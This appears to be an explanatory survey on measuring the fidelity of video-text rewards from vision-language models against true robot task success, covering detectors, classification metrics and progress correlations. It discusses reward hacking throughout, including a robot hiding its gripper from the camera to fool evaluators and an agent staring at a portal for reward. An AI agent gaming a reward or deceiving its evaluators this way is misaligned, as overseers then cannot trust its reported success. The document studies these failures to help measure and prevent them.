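# Measuring the fidelity of video-text rewards against true task success

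## What a video-text reward is and what it is compared with

A video-text reward is a score for how well footage of an agent matches a written description of its task. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated body or a video game character. A vision-language model, a neural network that handles images and text together, computes the score, and a learning algorithm then changes the agent's behaviour to raise it.

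Video-text rewards are appealing because writing reward functions by hand is laborious. Someone who wants a robot to close a drawer would otherwise have to write a program that reads the drawer's position and rewards the robot for moving it the right way, then write separate programs for a door and a button. Outside a simulator, the drawer's position may not be available at all. Writing a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer" takes almost no effort. But a video can match that sentence even if the drawer doesn't end up closed, and researchers have developed a range of methods for measuring how far the reward departs from true task success.

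### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each time step the environment is in some state $s_t$ (where the arm and the drawer are). The agent takes an action $a_t$ (a motor command), the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, $\pi$ for short. One run from start to finish is an episode, and a recorded episode is a rollout. The return of an episode adds up its rewards,

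$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return, and nothing else guides the search. If the reward pays more for hovering near the drawer than for closing it, training moves the robot towards hovering.

Below, $R$ is the true reward, which the designer has in mind, and $\hat R$ is the video-text reward used in its place.

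### From matching captions to paying an agent

Early video-text rewards are built on contrastive models. The best known is CLIP, which was trained on images and their accompanying text from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a sentence. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. A training batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions has $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the arrows of real pairs point in similar directions and the arrows of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs do not.

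The usual measure of similar direction is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use it directly as the reward:

$$\hat R(s) = \frac{\mathbf{v}(s)\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}(s)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}(s)$ is the embedding of the camera image of state $s$, and $\mathbf{t}$ is the embedding of the task sentence. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

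CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures, not to tell a finished task from an unfinished one. A picture of a robot hand resting on a half-open drawer may well fit "robot closing green drawer" better than a picture of a shut drawer with the robot gone.

### One image, a moving window, a whole episode

The formula above scores a single image, so the agent receives a reward at every step. Rocamonde and colleagues add an optional correction that pairs the goal sentence ("a humanoid robot kneeling") with a neutral one ("a humanoid robot"). The line through the two sentence embeddings gives a direction from the ordinary scene to the goal, and the method partly removes the components of the image embedding that lie off that line. Even with this correction, a single image doesn't show motion, so the reward can't distinguish a drawer that the robot has just pushed shut from one that was never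 open.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also start from CLIP-style similarities but turn them into a yes or a no. They compare the task sentence $l$ with other goals $l'$ from the same environment,

$$p = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{l}/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_{l'}/\tau)} ,$$

and pay 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold, 0 otherwise. (The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula favours the best match.) The reward now depends on the company the sentence keeps. "Close the drawer" wins easily against "lift the cup". Against "push the drawer halfway" it might not.

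A reward can capture some motion by scoring a moving window of frames. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a contrastive model, MineCLIP, on YouTube videos of the game Minecraft and their transcripts, and used it at each step to score the agent's latest 16 frames, ignoring anything earlier. An image encoder embeds each frame, and a second component merges the 16 embeddings into one video embedding. One version of this component averages them, which discards their order, so a clip of a drawer closing would get the same score if played backwards. The other version uses attention layers, which capture more of what happens over time. To calculate the reward, the method takes the probability $P_G$ that the clip matches the goal rather than one of several wrong prompts, and subtracts the probability of guessing correctly at random: $r = \max(P_G - 1/N_T,\, 0)$, where $N_T$ is the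 number of prompts.

At the far end, *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives one score for the whole episode. It records the episode, reduces the video to 32 frames and embeds them with S3D, a video model trained on clips of people doing everyday things. (Despite the name, it does not use CLIP.) The reward is zero at every step but the last, where it equals $\mathbf{z}^{d}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{v}$, the scalar product of the embeddings of the description (for example, "Robot closing green drawer") and the video. This single number does not show which of the robot's movements earned it. The product is also not divided by the embeddings' lengths, so a video can score higher because its embedding is longer, not only because it points in the right direction.

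Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, use a hybrid reward that scores the video so far at every step. They found that embedding the video and sentence separately and then taking a cosine lost too much of the information about task completion, so they trained a network that takes in both together and outputs the similarity. The training objective is still contrastive, but it also penalises any fall in the score from one step to the next of a successful video.

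### Scores from generative models

Many rewards from 2025 and 2026 come from generative vision-language models, which take images and text as input and generate a text answer. These models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can therefore compute the reward from the written answer or from these probabilities.

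Generative Value Learning, a method that Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, take as their main point of comparison, uses the written answer. It gives the model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks for a progress figure for each. *TOPReward* uses the probabilities. It presents the video up to time $t$ with the statement that the robot completes the task, and the reward is

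$$r_t = \log p(\text{"True"} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}) .$$

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) weighs the tokens "true" and "false" against each other to get the probability that an attempt had succeeded by its end, and warns that this number does not measure progress during the attempt. The choice of readout matters even when the model stays the same. *VLAW* (2026) describes a reward model whose yes-or-no answers passed a fair number of failed attempts as successes. Counting an attempt as successful only when the probability of "yes" was high sharply reduced these false positives.

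Contrastive and generative scores come from models that differ in training and in how they process the video, so a finding about the fidelity of one score is weak evidence about the fidelity of the other.

### What stands in for the truth

To check these scores, a researcher must compare them with a measure of true task success. In a simulator, that measure is usually a success detector, a program that reads the simulator's internal state and returns 1 if the task is done and 0 otherwise. For the drawer, it might return 1 once the drawer is within a small distance of fully closed. Fan and colleagues supply such detectors for some of their Minecraft tasks. For others, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, nobody has a practical way to write one.

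A success detector is code that someone wrote, and it can be wrong about whether a robot completed its task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the detectors of three robot benchmarks. A language model compared each instruction with the detector's code, proposed situations in which the two should disagree and built them in the simulator. The unmodified detector then ran on each situation, and a separate model reviewed pictures of the scene. The audit found dozens of defects. About two thirds were phantom successes, in which the detector accepts an execution that does not satisfy the instruction. One detector reported that a computer mouse had been placed on its stand while the gripper still held it in the air, because the code checked the command to open the gripper and not the position of the fingers. The rest were silent failures, in which the detector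 rejects an execution that does satisfy the instruction. One detector rejected a robot that had picked up two bottles as told, because the code also required the bottles to be at the centre of the table.

Benchmark builders commonly validate a success detector by testing it on a scripted expert's runs. This can miss mismatches between the detector's code and the instruction, because they appear in unusual situations that a learning agent reaches but the expert never does. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an analysis that traced nearly a quarter of one strong agent's failed episodes to such mismatches, in which the instruction left the success criteria unstated or contradicted them.

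Detectors also differ in the data they can use. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) gives every simulated episode two labels. One is a flag that is easy to compute from the robot's joint readings, a check that a real robot could also run. The other is the outcome according to the object's actual position. An arm can complete a perfect pushing motion in front of a jammed drawer, and the flag would still indicate success.

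A hand-written dense reward gives a finer standard because it rewards progress at every step. In one example from the appendix to *MineDojo*, for milking a cow, the agent receives a reward each time it gets closer to the cow than it has been so far in the episode, in proportion to the distance gained, and a large reward for getting the milk. There is no penalty for moving away. A designer chose the sizes of these rewards and chose distance as the measure of progress, and another designer could have chosen differently. Meta-World, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has had two versions of its hand-written rewards, and *Meta-World+* (2025) found that the inconsistency between them had led researchers to wrong conclusions about which learning algorithms work better. A video-text reward that correlates well with a dense reward matches one designer's view of progress.

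When a program cannot check whether a task succeeded, a person watches the video and decides. People can recognise something like a haunted house, but they see only what the camera shows. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that fooled evaluators by placing its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. About a third of the community videos that Chen collected were too ambiguous to label as success or failure. Relying on video also limits how well human labels can test a video-text reward. If both use the same camera view, neither will catch an error that the view hides, and the two will still agree.

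So "the reward agrees with true success" is an incomplete sentence until one knows which detector, formula or person supplied the truth.

### Fidelity and exploitability

Even if the standard is sound, a reward has two properties to measure, and it can do well on one and badly on the other.

Fidelity is how closely the video-text reward agrees with true success, averaged over a stated set of behaviour. For example, given a collection of videos in which a robot either closes a drawer or fails to, we can count how often the score distinguishes the successes from the failures. A different collection could give a different result.

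Exploitability concerns the best-scoring behaviour the agent can reach. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that training could arrive at, training heads for

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat g\,\big],$$

where $\hat g$ is the return under the video-text reward, and the thing to know is whether $\hat\pi$ closes the drawer. Imagine that the robot can park its arm so that it hides the gap, and that the model scores the resulting picture very highly. If hardly any video in the collection contains this pose, it barely touches the average. A learning agent that stumbles on the pose will repeat it, because it pays. Training changes how often each behaviour occurs, and it favours the behaviour on which the score is too generous.

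*MineDojo* reports that when the reward was MineCLIP's raw probability and the target was stationary, such as a portal, the agent could learn to stare at it without moving closer. In ordinary gameplay footage, people who look straight at a portal are presumably often about to walk up to it, so the score could look reasonable there. *MineDojo* instead rewarded the change in probability, $P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$. Summed over an episode without discounting, these changes equal the last probability minus the first, so further staring adds no reward.

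*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds the same contrast into a definition. In the paper's terms, $\hat R$ is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with $R$ over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising $\hat R$ yields less true reward than the base policy earned. This threshold is demanding enough to exclude a robot that never closed the drawer under the base policy and still does not after its score has climbed, though most people would call that hacking too.

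Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They show that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. Almost any useful video-text reward is therefore hackable in principle. Whether a given agent finds an error it can exploit depends on what its body and surroundings allow and on how long it searches.

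### Moments, episodes and policies

Researchers can compare $\hat R$ with the true reward at single moments by sampling frames, or transitions from one state to the next, and comparing the two rewards on each. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such comparison, EPIC distance, which ignores differences that never change the best policy. It requires no training run, but it provides little information when a reward stays at zero until the episode ends, as RoboCLIP's does.

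Comparing whole episodes means checking whether the rollout with the higher total video-text reward also has the better true outcome. Small errors can add up in that total. For example, a reward that is slightly too high when a hand hovers at the drawer looks nearly right frame by frame, but over an episode of hovering the error accumulates at every step.

At the last level, the researcher trains an agent on $\hat R$ and measures the resulting policy's true success. Only this comparison includes the agent's search for high scores, so it bears most directly on exploitability. Gleave and colleagues point out that a poor result may be due to the learning algorithm rather than the reward, and that a good result may not hold when the environment changes. Suppose the owner prefers a closed drawer to an untouched one, and an untouched drawer to one torn off its rails, while the reward ranks closed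 first but reverses the other two. The trained robot closes the drawer, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If the drawer then jams, the same reward favours tearing it out.

Some training runs add a reward for true success to the video-text reward, as Fan and colleagues did on the Minecraft tasks that had a detector and Alakuijala and colleagues did on Meta-World. A high success rate in such a run shows that the video-text reward helped, or at least did not hinder learning, but not that the agent would have learned the task from that reward alone.

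## Agreement with success detectors on recorded episodes

The simplest way to check a video-text reward is to convert it to a yes-or-no label and count how often that label matches a success detector's output. This can be done on recorded episodes, without training an agent. But the results are easy to misread, mostly because they depend on which episodes are included.

### Counting the four outcomes

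For example, an evaluation could use 500 recorded attempts at closing a drawer. The attempts should come from several policies, including some poor ones, because expert demonstrations alone would contain almost no failures to test the reward model on. The success detector labels each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the reward model scores its video.

The researcher then needs one score per episode, which RoboCLIP's reward already provides. A reward given at every step can be reduced to its last value, its highest value or its total, and the choice affects the error rate. Suppose an episode counts as a success if any clip in it passes, and the model wrongly passes 2% of clips that show no success. If the errors are independent, a failed episode of 20 clips has a 33% chance of passing ($1 - 0.98^{20}$).

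The reward accepts an episode if the score exceeds a threshold $c$ and rejects it otherwise. Comparison with the detector gives four counts: accepted successes (true positives, TP), accepted failures (false positives, FP), rejected successes (false negatives, FN) and rejected failures (true negatives, TN). The usual summaries are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

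Precision is the share of accepted episodes that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful episodes that the reward accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are. *MineDojo* uses it to summarise how well MineCLIP matches human labels. F1 does not include true negatives, but the false positive rate does. That rate is $FP/(FP+TN)$, the share of failures that the reward accepts. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of failures that the reward rejects, so a coin toss scores 50% whatever the mix of successes and failures.

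*VLAW* trains a robot policy partly on videos from a learned simulator, using a fine-tuned generative model to select the videos in which the task succeeds. To check this filter, the researchers labelled 40 trajectories by hand and used those labels in place of a success detector. They compared two ways of interpreting the model's output.

| Rule for accepting | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
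|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written answer is "yes" | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 65% | 68% | 0.67 |
| The probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 83% | 45% | 0.59 |

The stricter rule has the lower F1 but suits the purpose better. The policy learns to imitate every accepted video, so a false positive trains it on a failure, while replacing a discarded success takes only computing time. The false positive rate is uncertain, however, because there were only 18 failures. Two of them were false positives, a rate of 11% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 33%).

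### Where to put the threshold

Lowering $c$ lets in more successes and more failures. A precision-recall curve plots the two quantities against each other as $c$ varies, and Baumli and colleagues drew such curves for CLIP rewards of several sizes on a fixed set of trajectories. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate instead. The area under it, AUROC, has a handy interpretation. Draw one success and one failure at random, and write $\hat s$ for the score:

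$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(\hat s_{\text{success}} > \hat s_{\text{failure}}\big) + \tfrac12 \Pr\big(\hat s_{\text{success}} = \hat s_{\text{failure}}\big).$$

A value of 0.5 means that the ordering is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success outscores every failure.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a model can have a high AUROC and still classify episodes poorly at a given threshold. Chen scored many models on 459 episodes from labs and robots outside RoboJev's robot training data. Robometer-4B, a reward model for robot videos, reached an AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 59.8%. Liquid D1, with nearly the same AUROC (0.828), reached 74.7%. Robometer ranked most successes above most failures, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for separating them. The choice of threshold matters a lot if the agent receives a reward of 1 for scores above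 it and 0 for scores below it.

Trying every threshold on the test episodes and reporting the best result inflates the measured accuracy of any reward, even a useless one. If the scores are random numbers and the test set holds 10 successes and 10 failures, the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 62% on average. With 100 of each, it still gives 54%. Choosing the threshold on other episodes and keeping it fixed avoids this bias. Chen calibrated RoboJev on separate validation data and kept the threshold at 0.5, but acknowledges having inspected the test sets during development, which introduces a milder form of the same bias.

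### The same reward at a different success rate

On a test set of 500 successes and 500 failures, a reward that accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures accepts 475 successes and 25 failures. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95.

Early in training, when only 2% of episodes succeed, 1,000 episodes include 20 successes, and the same reward accepts 19 of them. It also accepts 5% of the 980 failures, which is 49. Only 19 of the 68 accepted episodes, or 28%, are therefore true successes. F1 drops to 0.43, although the reward model's error rates on successes and failures have not changed.

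In general, for a success rate $p$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)} .$$

To restore a precision of 95% at $p = 0.02$, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The harm false positives do depends on which movements trigger them. False positives scattered over many unrelated movements act as noise, much of which learning may average out. But if they cluster on one movement that the robot can easily repeat, the robot will probably learn that movement.

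An unbalanced test set can also inflate a model's accuracy. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, re-tested RoboFAC-7B, a generative model built to detect robot failures, which had a published accuracy of 80.6%. Failures made up 79.7% of the published test set, so labeling every episode a failure would have scored about as well. On 30 successes and 30 failures from the same source, the model labeled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. At the original proportions, those error rates would give an accuracy of 81.1%, close to the published figure.

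Researchers sometimes deliberately sample verdicts in different proportions from those in ordinary use, because labelling is expensive and the rarer verdicts need enough examples. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computer programs, drew 30 accepted and 30 rejected episodes for each of 16 applications and had three people label them. It then reweighted the counts to undo the even split. To reweight correctly, one must know what each percentage is a share of. The paper's "false-negative rate" of 5.2% is the share of rejected episodes that were full successes (25 of 480). The share of successes that the judge missed is a different number, and it depends on how many episodes the judge accepts in ordinary use.

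### What recent evaluations found

Most recent evaluations of this kind test generative models. Papers often call these models success detectors too, but "judge" is a safer term because it distinguishes them from programs that read a simulator's state.

In an early example, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a generative model, to answer questions such as whether an agent in a simulated house had put a cactus to the left of a sofa. Human raters supplied the labels, by majority vote where they disagreed. Balanced accuracy was 83.4% on new episodes of familiar tasks and 85.0% when new agents performed familiar tasks, close to the roughly 88% that people reach given how often they disagree. It fell to 59.3% on unfamiliar tasks. Du and colleagues cautioned that anyone planning to train policies with such a detector should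 first study the effects of its false positives and false negatives.

RoboJev, from October 2026, shows how far judges have come. It receives ten frames from the main camera, plus the final frames from any other cameras, and computes a probability of success. Chen tested it on three sets of real-robot episodes:

- **A familiar robot.** On 268 episodes of the SO-101, a robot arm that also appears in the training data, balanced accuracy was 95.2% and AUROC 0.993.
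- **Unfamiliar labs and robots.** On the 459 episodes mentioned above, balanced accuracy was 78.2% and AUROC 0.890. The model that Chen started from, without any robot-specific training, did slightly better (79.4% and 0.900).
- **Community videos.** RoboJev judged correctly 126 of the 135 episodes that one person had labelled as clear successes or failures, or 93.3%.

The last figure leaves out the ambiguous third of the community videos. A reward model has to score those too, and the agent receives whatever score the model gives as its reward.

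The drop on unfamiliar robots is partly due to the threshold. RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and about 15 points on the unfamiliar robots. On the unfamiliar robots they were often too low, which made a threshold of 0.5 too strict. But the AUROC also fell, so changing the threshold would not have recovered all of the loss.

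General-purpose models came close to RoboJev with fewer images. Given four frames, GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the SO-101 and 77.8% on the unfamiliar robots, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 91.9% and 73.9%.

*FailBench* tested 13 generative judges on a broader set of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and its results were lower. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Two of the sources are simulated and take their labels from the simulator's success detector, as in the procedure above. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 on one and 0.72 on the other.

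Chen's test and *FailBench*, by Navasardyan and colleagues, both used ArmnetBench, a collection of SO-101 episodes in which an operator standing by the robot recorded each outcome. On these episodes, the best judge in *FailBench* reached 0.78, well below the newer models in Chen's test. Better models probably explain much of the gap, but the episodes also differed. *FailBench* kept only the most successful policy's rollouts, whereas Chen's test drew on seven policies. A strong policy's failures are likely to look more like successes.

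Agreement also depends heavily on the type of task. The judges in *FailBench* did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on whether two objects were touching. On a set of fine assembly tasks, no judge exceeded 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of one judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, without a fixed protocol, and found that it often included a doubt but still ended in "success". For example, the judge labeled a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. False positives like this are the worrying errors for a reward, because they reward the agent for almost finishing.

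### When the detector is wrong

All these figures are calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. A programmatic detector checks whether the simulator's state meets a written condition, but usually not how the robot reached that state. A robot that bumps a drawer shut with its elbow passes, as does one that slams it hard enough to break a real drawer, unless the detector also checks for that. Written criteria for human labellers can also be lenient. *VLAW* counts a scooping attempt as a success if enough of the snacks reach the bowl and most of what the robot moved is inside, so some may end up on the table.

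Song and colleagues found 61 defects in three benchmarks and sorted them by cause. In 17 cases the detector omitted a condition that the instruction requires, and in 15 it added one that the instruction does not mention. In 16 it relied on an indirect signal, such as the command sent to the gripper. Ten came from loose geometric criteria. For example, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as being in the cup. In the remaining three, the detector accepted a momentary success. One detector accepted a stack of three blocks that was already toppling, which ended the episode before the blocks hit the table.

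The detector may also check a different task from the one in the instruction. An audit in *Faster and Better?* (2026) found 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks. In one task, the instruction is to grasp a painting, but the robot in the demonstration presses a button and passes. If a video-text reward correctly gave this demonstration a low score, that score would be counted as a false negative. Other bugs are outside the detector, in how a benchmark loads its instructions or sets up the scene. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the audit's corrections raised one baseline's success rate on a set of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%.

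Detector errors limit the agreement that even a perfect reward could achieve. Song and colleagues repaired the faulty detectors and rescored the same rollouts from published policies. For the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, 10.2% of the original successes became failures. If the repaired verdicts are right, a perfect video-text reward would reject those episodes, and its recall against the original detectors would be just under 90%. On the RoboDojo benchmark, the repairs changed 9.1% of all verdicts for one policy, all from failure to success, so a perfect reward would have false positives when scored against the original detectors.

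A researcher can catch such cases by watching the episodes on which the reward and the detector disagree. Errors that both make are harder to find because they count as agreement. For example, both would wrongly treat an episode as a success if the gripper still held the mouse above its stand but hid the gap from the camera.

These faults raise detectors' error rates more for some policies than for others. In a bell-clicking task, the original detector counted an episode as a success if the gripper merely stopped above the bell. After the detector was fixed, the success rate of the X-VLA policy fell from 95% to 20%, while the LingBot-VA policy kept all its successes.

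### From the recorded mix to the trained mix

The same is true of a video-text reward, and it is the main limit of this whole method. The precision formula corrects for a change in the success rate, but it assumes that the false positive rate $f$ stays put. In fact $f$ is an average over different kinds of failure,

$$f = \sum_k w_k\, a_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of failures that are of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that the reward accepts that kind. Training changes the shares.

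In the example of the robot that can park its arm in front of the gap, the reward might accept 90% of the episodes that end in this pose and 4% of other failures. If the pose makes up 1% of the recorded failures, the false positive rate $f$ is $0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.04$, or about 5%, the same as for the excellent reward in the earlier example. If training then raises the pose to 80% of failures, the false positive rate rises to 73%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

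In practice, error rates vary with the kind of episode. *OSReward* (2026) tested a judge of computer-using agents that bases its verdict on the last five screenshots. Its false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 on episodes longer than 16 steps, because the last few screenshots are often not enough to confirm that a long task is complete. An agent that learned to prolong its episodes would be more likely to have its failures scored as successes.

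By contrast, Du and colleagues' judge still had a balanced accuracy of 85.0% on new agents that behaved differently. But those agents had not been trained to raise the judge's score, so they had no particular reason to behave in ways it misjudged.

A larger test set can still miss rare failures. If one failure in a thousand shows the arm in front of the gap, a set of 157 failures, the number in RoboJev's SO-101 test, has about an 85% chance of containing no example of that pose. Inspecting the highest-scoring episodes, instead of averaging over all of them, would reveal the pose only if the recordings included it.

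## Correlation with progress and with hand-written rewards

A reward that detects success perfectly can still be of little help early in training, when nearly every episode fails. If every failure earns 0, the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring the attempts that came closest. To guide learning, the reward must also rank partial progress correctly. In a drawer-closing task, for example, it should score a hand on the handle above a hand in mid-air, and a nearly shut drawer above one that is wide open.

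A reward model can be good at identifying completed tasks but bad at tracking changes during an episode. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. One of them, RoboReward, is a generative model that grades an episode from 1 to 5. Among the 10% of episodes with its highest final grades, the share that were fully completed was about twice that of a random 10%. But when the state of the task changed from one second to the next, RoboReward's grade stayed the same about three quarters of the time. Benchmarks that grade only the end of an episode, such as RoboRewardBench, don't detect this weakness.

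### Two ways to score an ordering

Pairwise accuracy compares the video-text reward with a true reward, usually a hand-written dense one. Take pairs of moments whose true rewards differ, and write each pair so that $R(s_i) > R(s_j)$. Over a set $P$ of such pairs,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat R(s_i) > \hat R(s_j)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50%. (If the true reward is only ever 0 or 1, this is the AUROC of the previous section, apart from ties.) The moments can come from different episodes, including very bad ones.

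Value-order correlation, or VOC, needs no true reward. It takes a video of a successful attempt and assumes that later frames show more progress. The researcher ranks the $n$ frames by score and by time, and computes the rank correlation. Without ties, this is

$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_t$ is the difference between the two ranks of frame $t$. A value of 1 means that the scores rise throughout, 0 that they have no consistent trend, and −1 that they fall throughout.

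Suppose five frames of a closing drawer score 0.21, 0.24, 0.23, 0.29 and 0.31. Their score ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, so their differences from the frame order are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0. The squared differences add up to 2, and VOC is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

If the model scores a hand on a half-open drawer higher than a shut drawer, the five scores might be 0.21, 0.24, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.23. Their ranks are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, the squared differences between rank and frame position add up to 12, and VOC falls to 0.4. The drop is this large only because the clip is short. In a 50-frame video where the last frame ranks second from the bottom and the rest are in order, VOC is still a high 0.89, even though the finished drawer scores below 48 of the 49 frames before it.

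VOC also compares frames only within a single video, so a model could score every frame of a failed attempt higher than every frame of a successful one without lowering its VOC.

### One backbone, six training objectives

Papers on contrastive rewards often introduce a new training objective, new data and a new network together, so it is hard to tell which helped. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) varied only the objective in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. For each objective, they fine-tuned the base version of SigLIP2, a contrastive model, on 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, filmed from three camera views. They kept three tasks out of the training data: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

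The simplest of the six objectives is the triplet loss. It takes the task sentence, an earlier frame $i$ and a later frame $j$ of the same demonstration, and penalises the model unless the later frame matches the sentence better by some margin $\alpha$ (here 0.3):

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; S(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{v}_i) - S(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{v}_j) + \alpha\big),$$

where $S$ is the similarity of two embeddings. The other five come from earlier methods:

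- **TCN with text** also asks the later frame to match the sentence better than the earlier one does, and adds frames from other demonstrations as wrong answers.
- **R3M** adds a term that gives frames close together in time similar embeddings and frames far apart different ones.
- **VIP with text** pushes the embeddings of neighbouring frames apart while pulling frames towards the task sentence.
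- **VIP with text and images** adds the original version of that objective, in which a later frame takes the place of the sentence.
- **LIV** adds to both VIP terms a contrastive term that matches each demonstration with its own sentence.

To measure pairwise accuracy, Roy and colleagues collected random and sub-optimal rollouts, drew 10,000 pairs of moments per task, and labelled them using Meta-World's dense reward. They measured VOC on 50 expert trajectories per task. The averages below cover all three tasks and are shown for each camera alone and for the mean of the three cameras' scores. The drawer and door columns use that mean.

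| Objective | Pairwise, average | VOC, average | Pairwise, drawer | VOC, drawer | Pairwise, door | VOC, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned SigLIP2) | 46.9% | −0.18 | 42.1% | −0.29 | 57.3% | 0.12 |
| TCN with text | 65.9% | 0.60 | 62.3% | 0.86 | 65.0% | 0.10 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.61 | 62.2% | 0.87 | 65.0% | 0.14 |
| VIP with text | 58.1% | 0.32 | 56.4% | 0.78 | 60.1% | −0.31 |
| VIP with text and images | 56.1% | 0.29 | 55.3% | 0.75 | 58.6% | −0.19 |
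| LIV | 52.1% | 0.34 | 47.9% | 0.80 | 54.2% | −0.01 |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 0.63 | 67.0% | 0.90 | 65.0% | 0.07 |

Without fine-tuning, the model did slightly worse than chance. From one camera, its VOC on the button task was −0.73, meaning that the match between the image and "press the button" tended to fall as the expert went to press it. The triplet loss scored best on both averages, which suggests that the more elaborate objectives were well regarded partly because of the data and architecture used with them. Its lead over R3M is small, though, particularly on VOC. LIV was unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate, so its row shows results for that objective in this set-up rather than for the original LIV model.

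Pairwise accuracy and VOC can disagree badly. On door opening, the triplet loss ordered 65.0% of pairs correctly, but its VOC was only 0.07 (6.7 on Roy and colleagues' percentage scale). On drawer opening, the LIV objective had a VOC of 0.80 but a pairwise accuracy below chance.

This is likely because the two tests cover different behaviour. In random rollouts the hand rarely moves the door, so most pairs probably differ in how close the hand is to the handle. A model that can judge only this distance will get many pairs right but fail to track progress once the expert starts to pull. Conversely, an expert's movements are so regular that a score can order the expert's frames well by tracking something incidental, such as how far the arm has stretched, and still be useless elsewhere.

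VOC also depends on the camera view. With the TCN text objective, VOC on the door task was −0.42 from one view and 0.43 from another. An agent trained with the first camera would tend to receive more reward at the start of the expert's path than at the end.

### A clock gets full marks

A reward that ignores the image and the instruction and returns the frame number, $\hat R_t = t$, has a VOC of exactly 1 on every video. It would do little better than chance at ranking pairs of moments from random rollouts by progress, because time and progress are almost unrelated in such rollouts.

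A contrastive model that scores one image at a time cannot count frames, although it can track something that tends to grow with time. A model that receives several frames in order can track elapsed time much more closely. *RynnValue* (2026) describes one way this happens in a generative model that predicts the time left until completion. If the model can access its own earlier predictions, it can extrapolate from them instead of using the new images. Its prediction curves are then smooth and do not react to failures. *RynnValue* counters this by sampling frames at irregular intervals, shuffling their order and blocking access to the earlier predictions.

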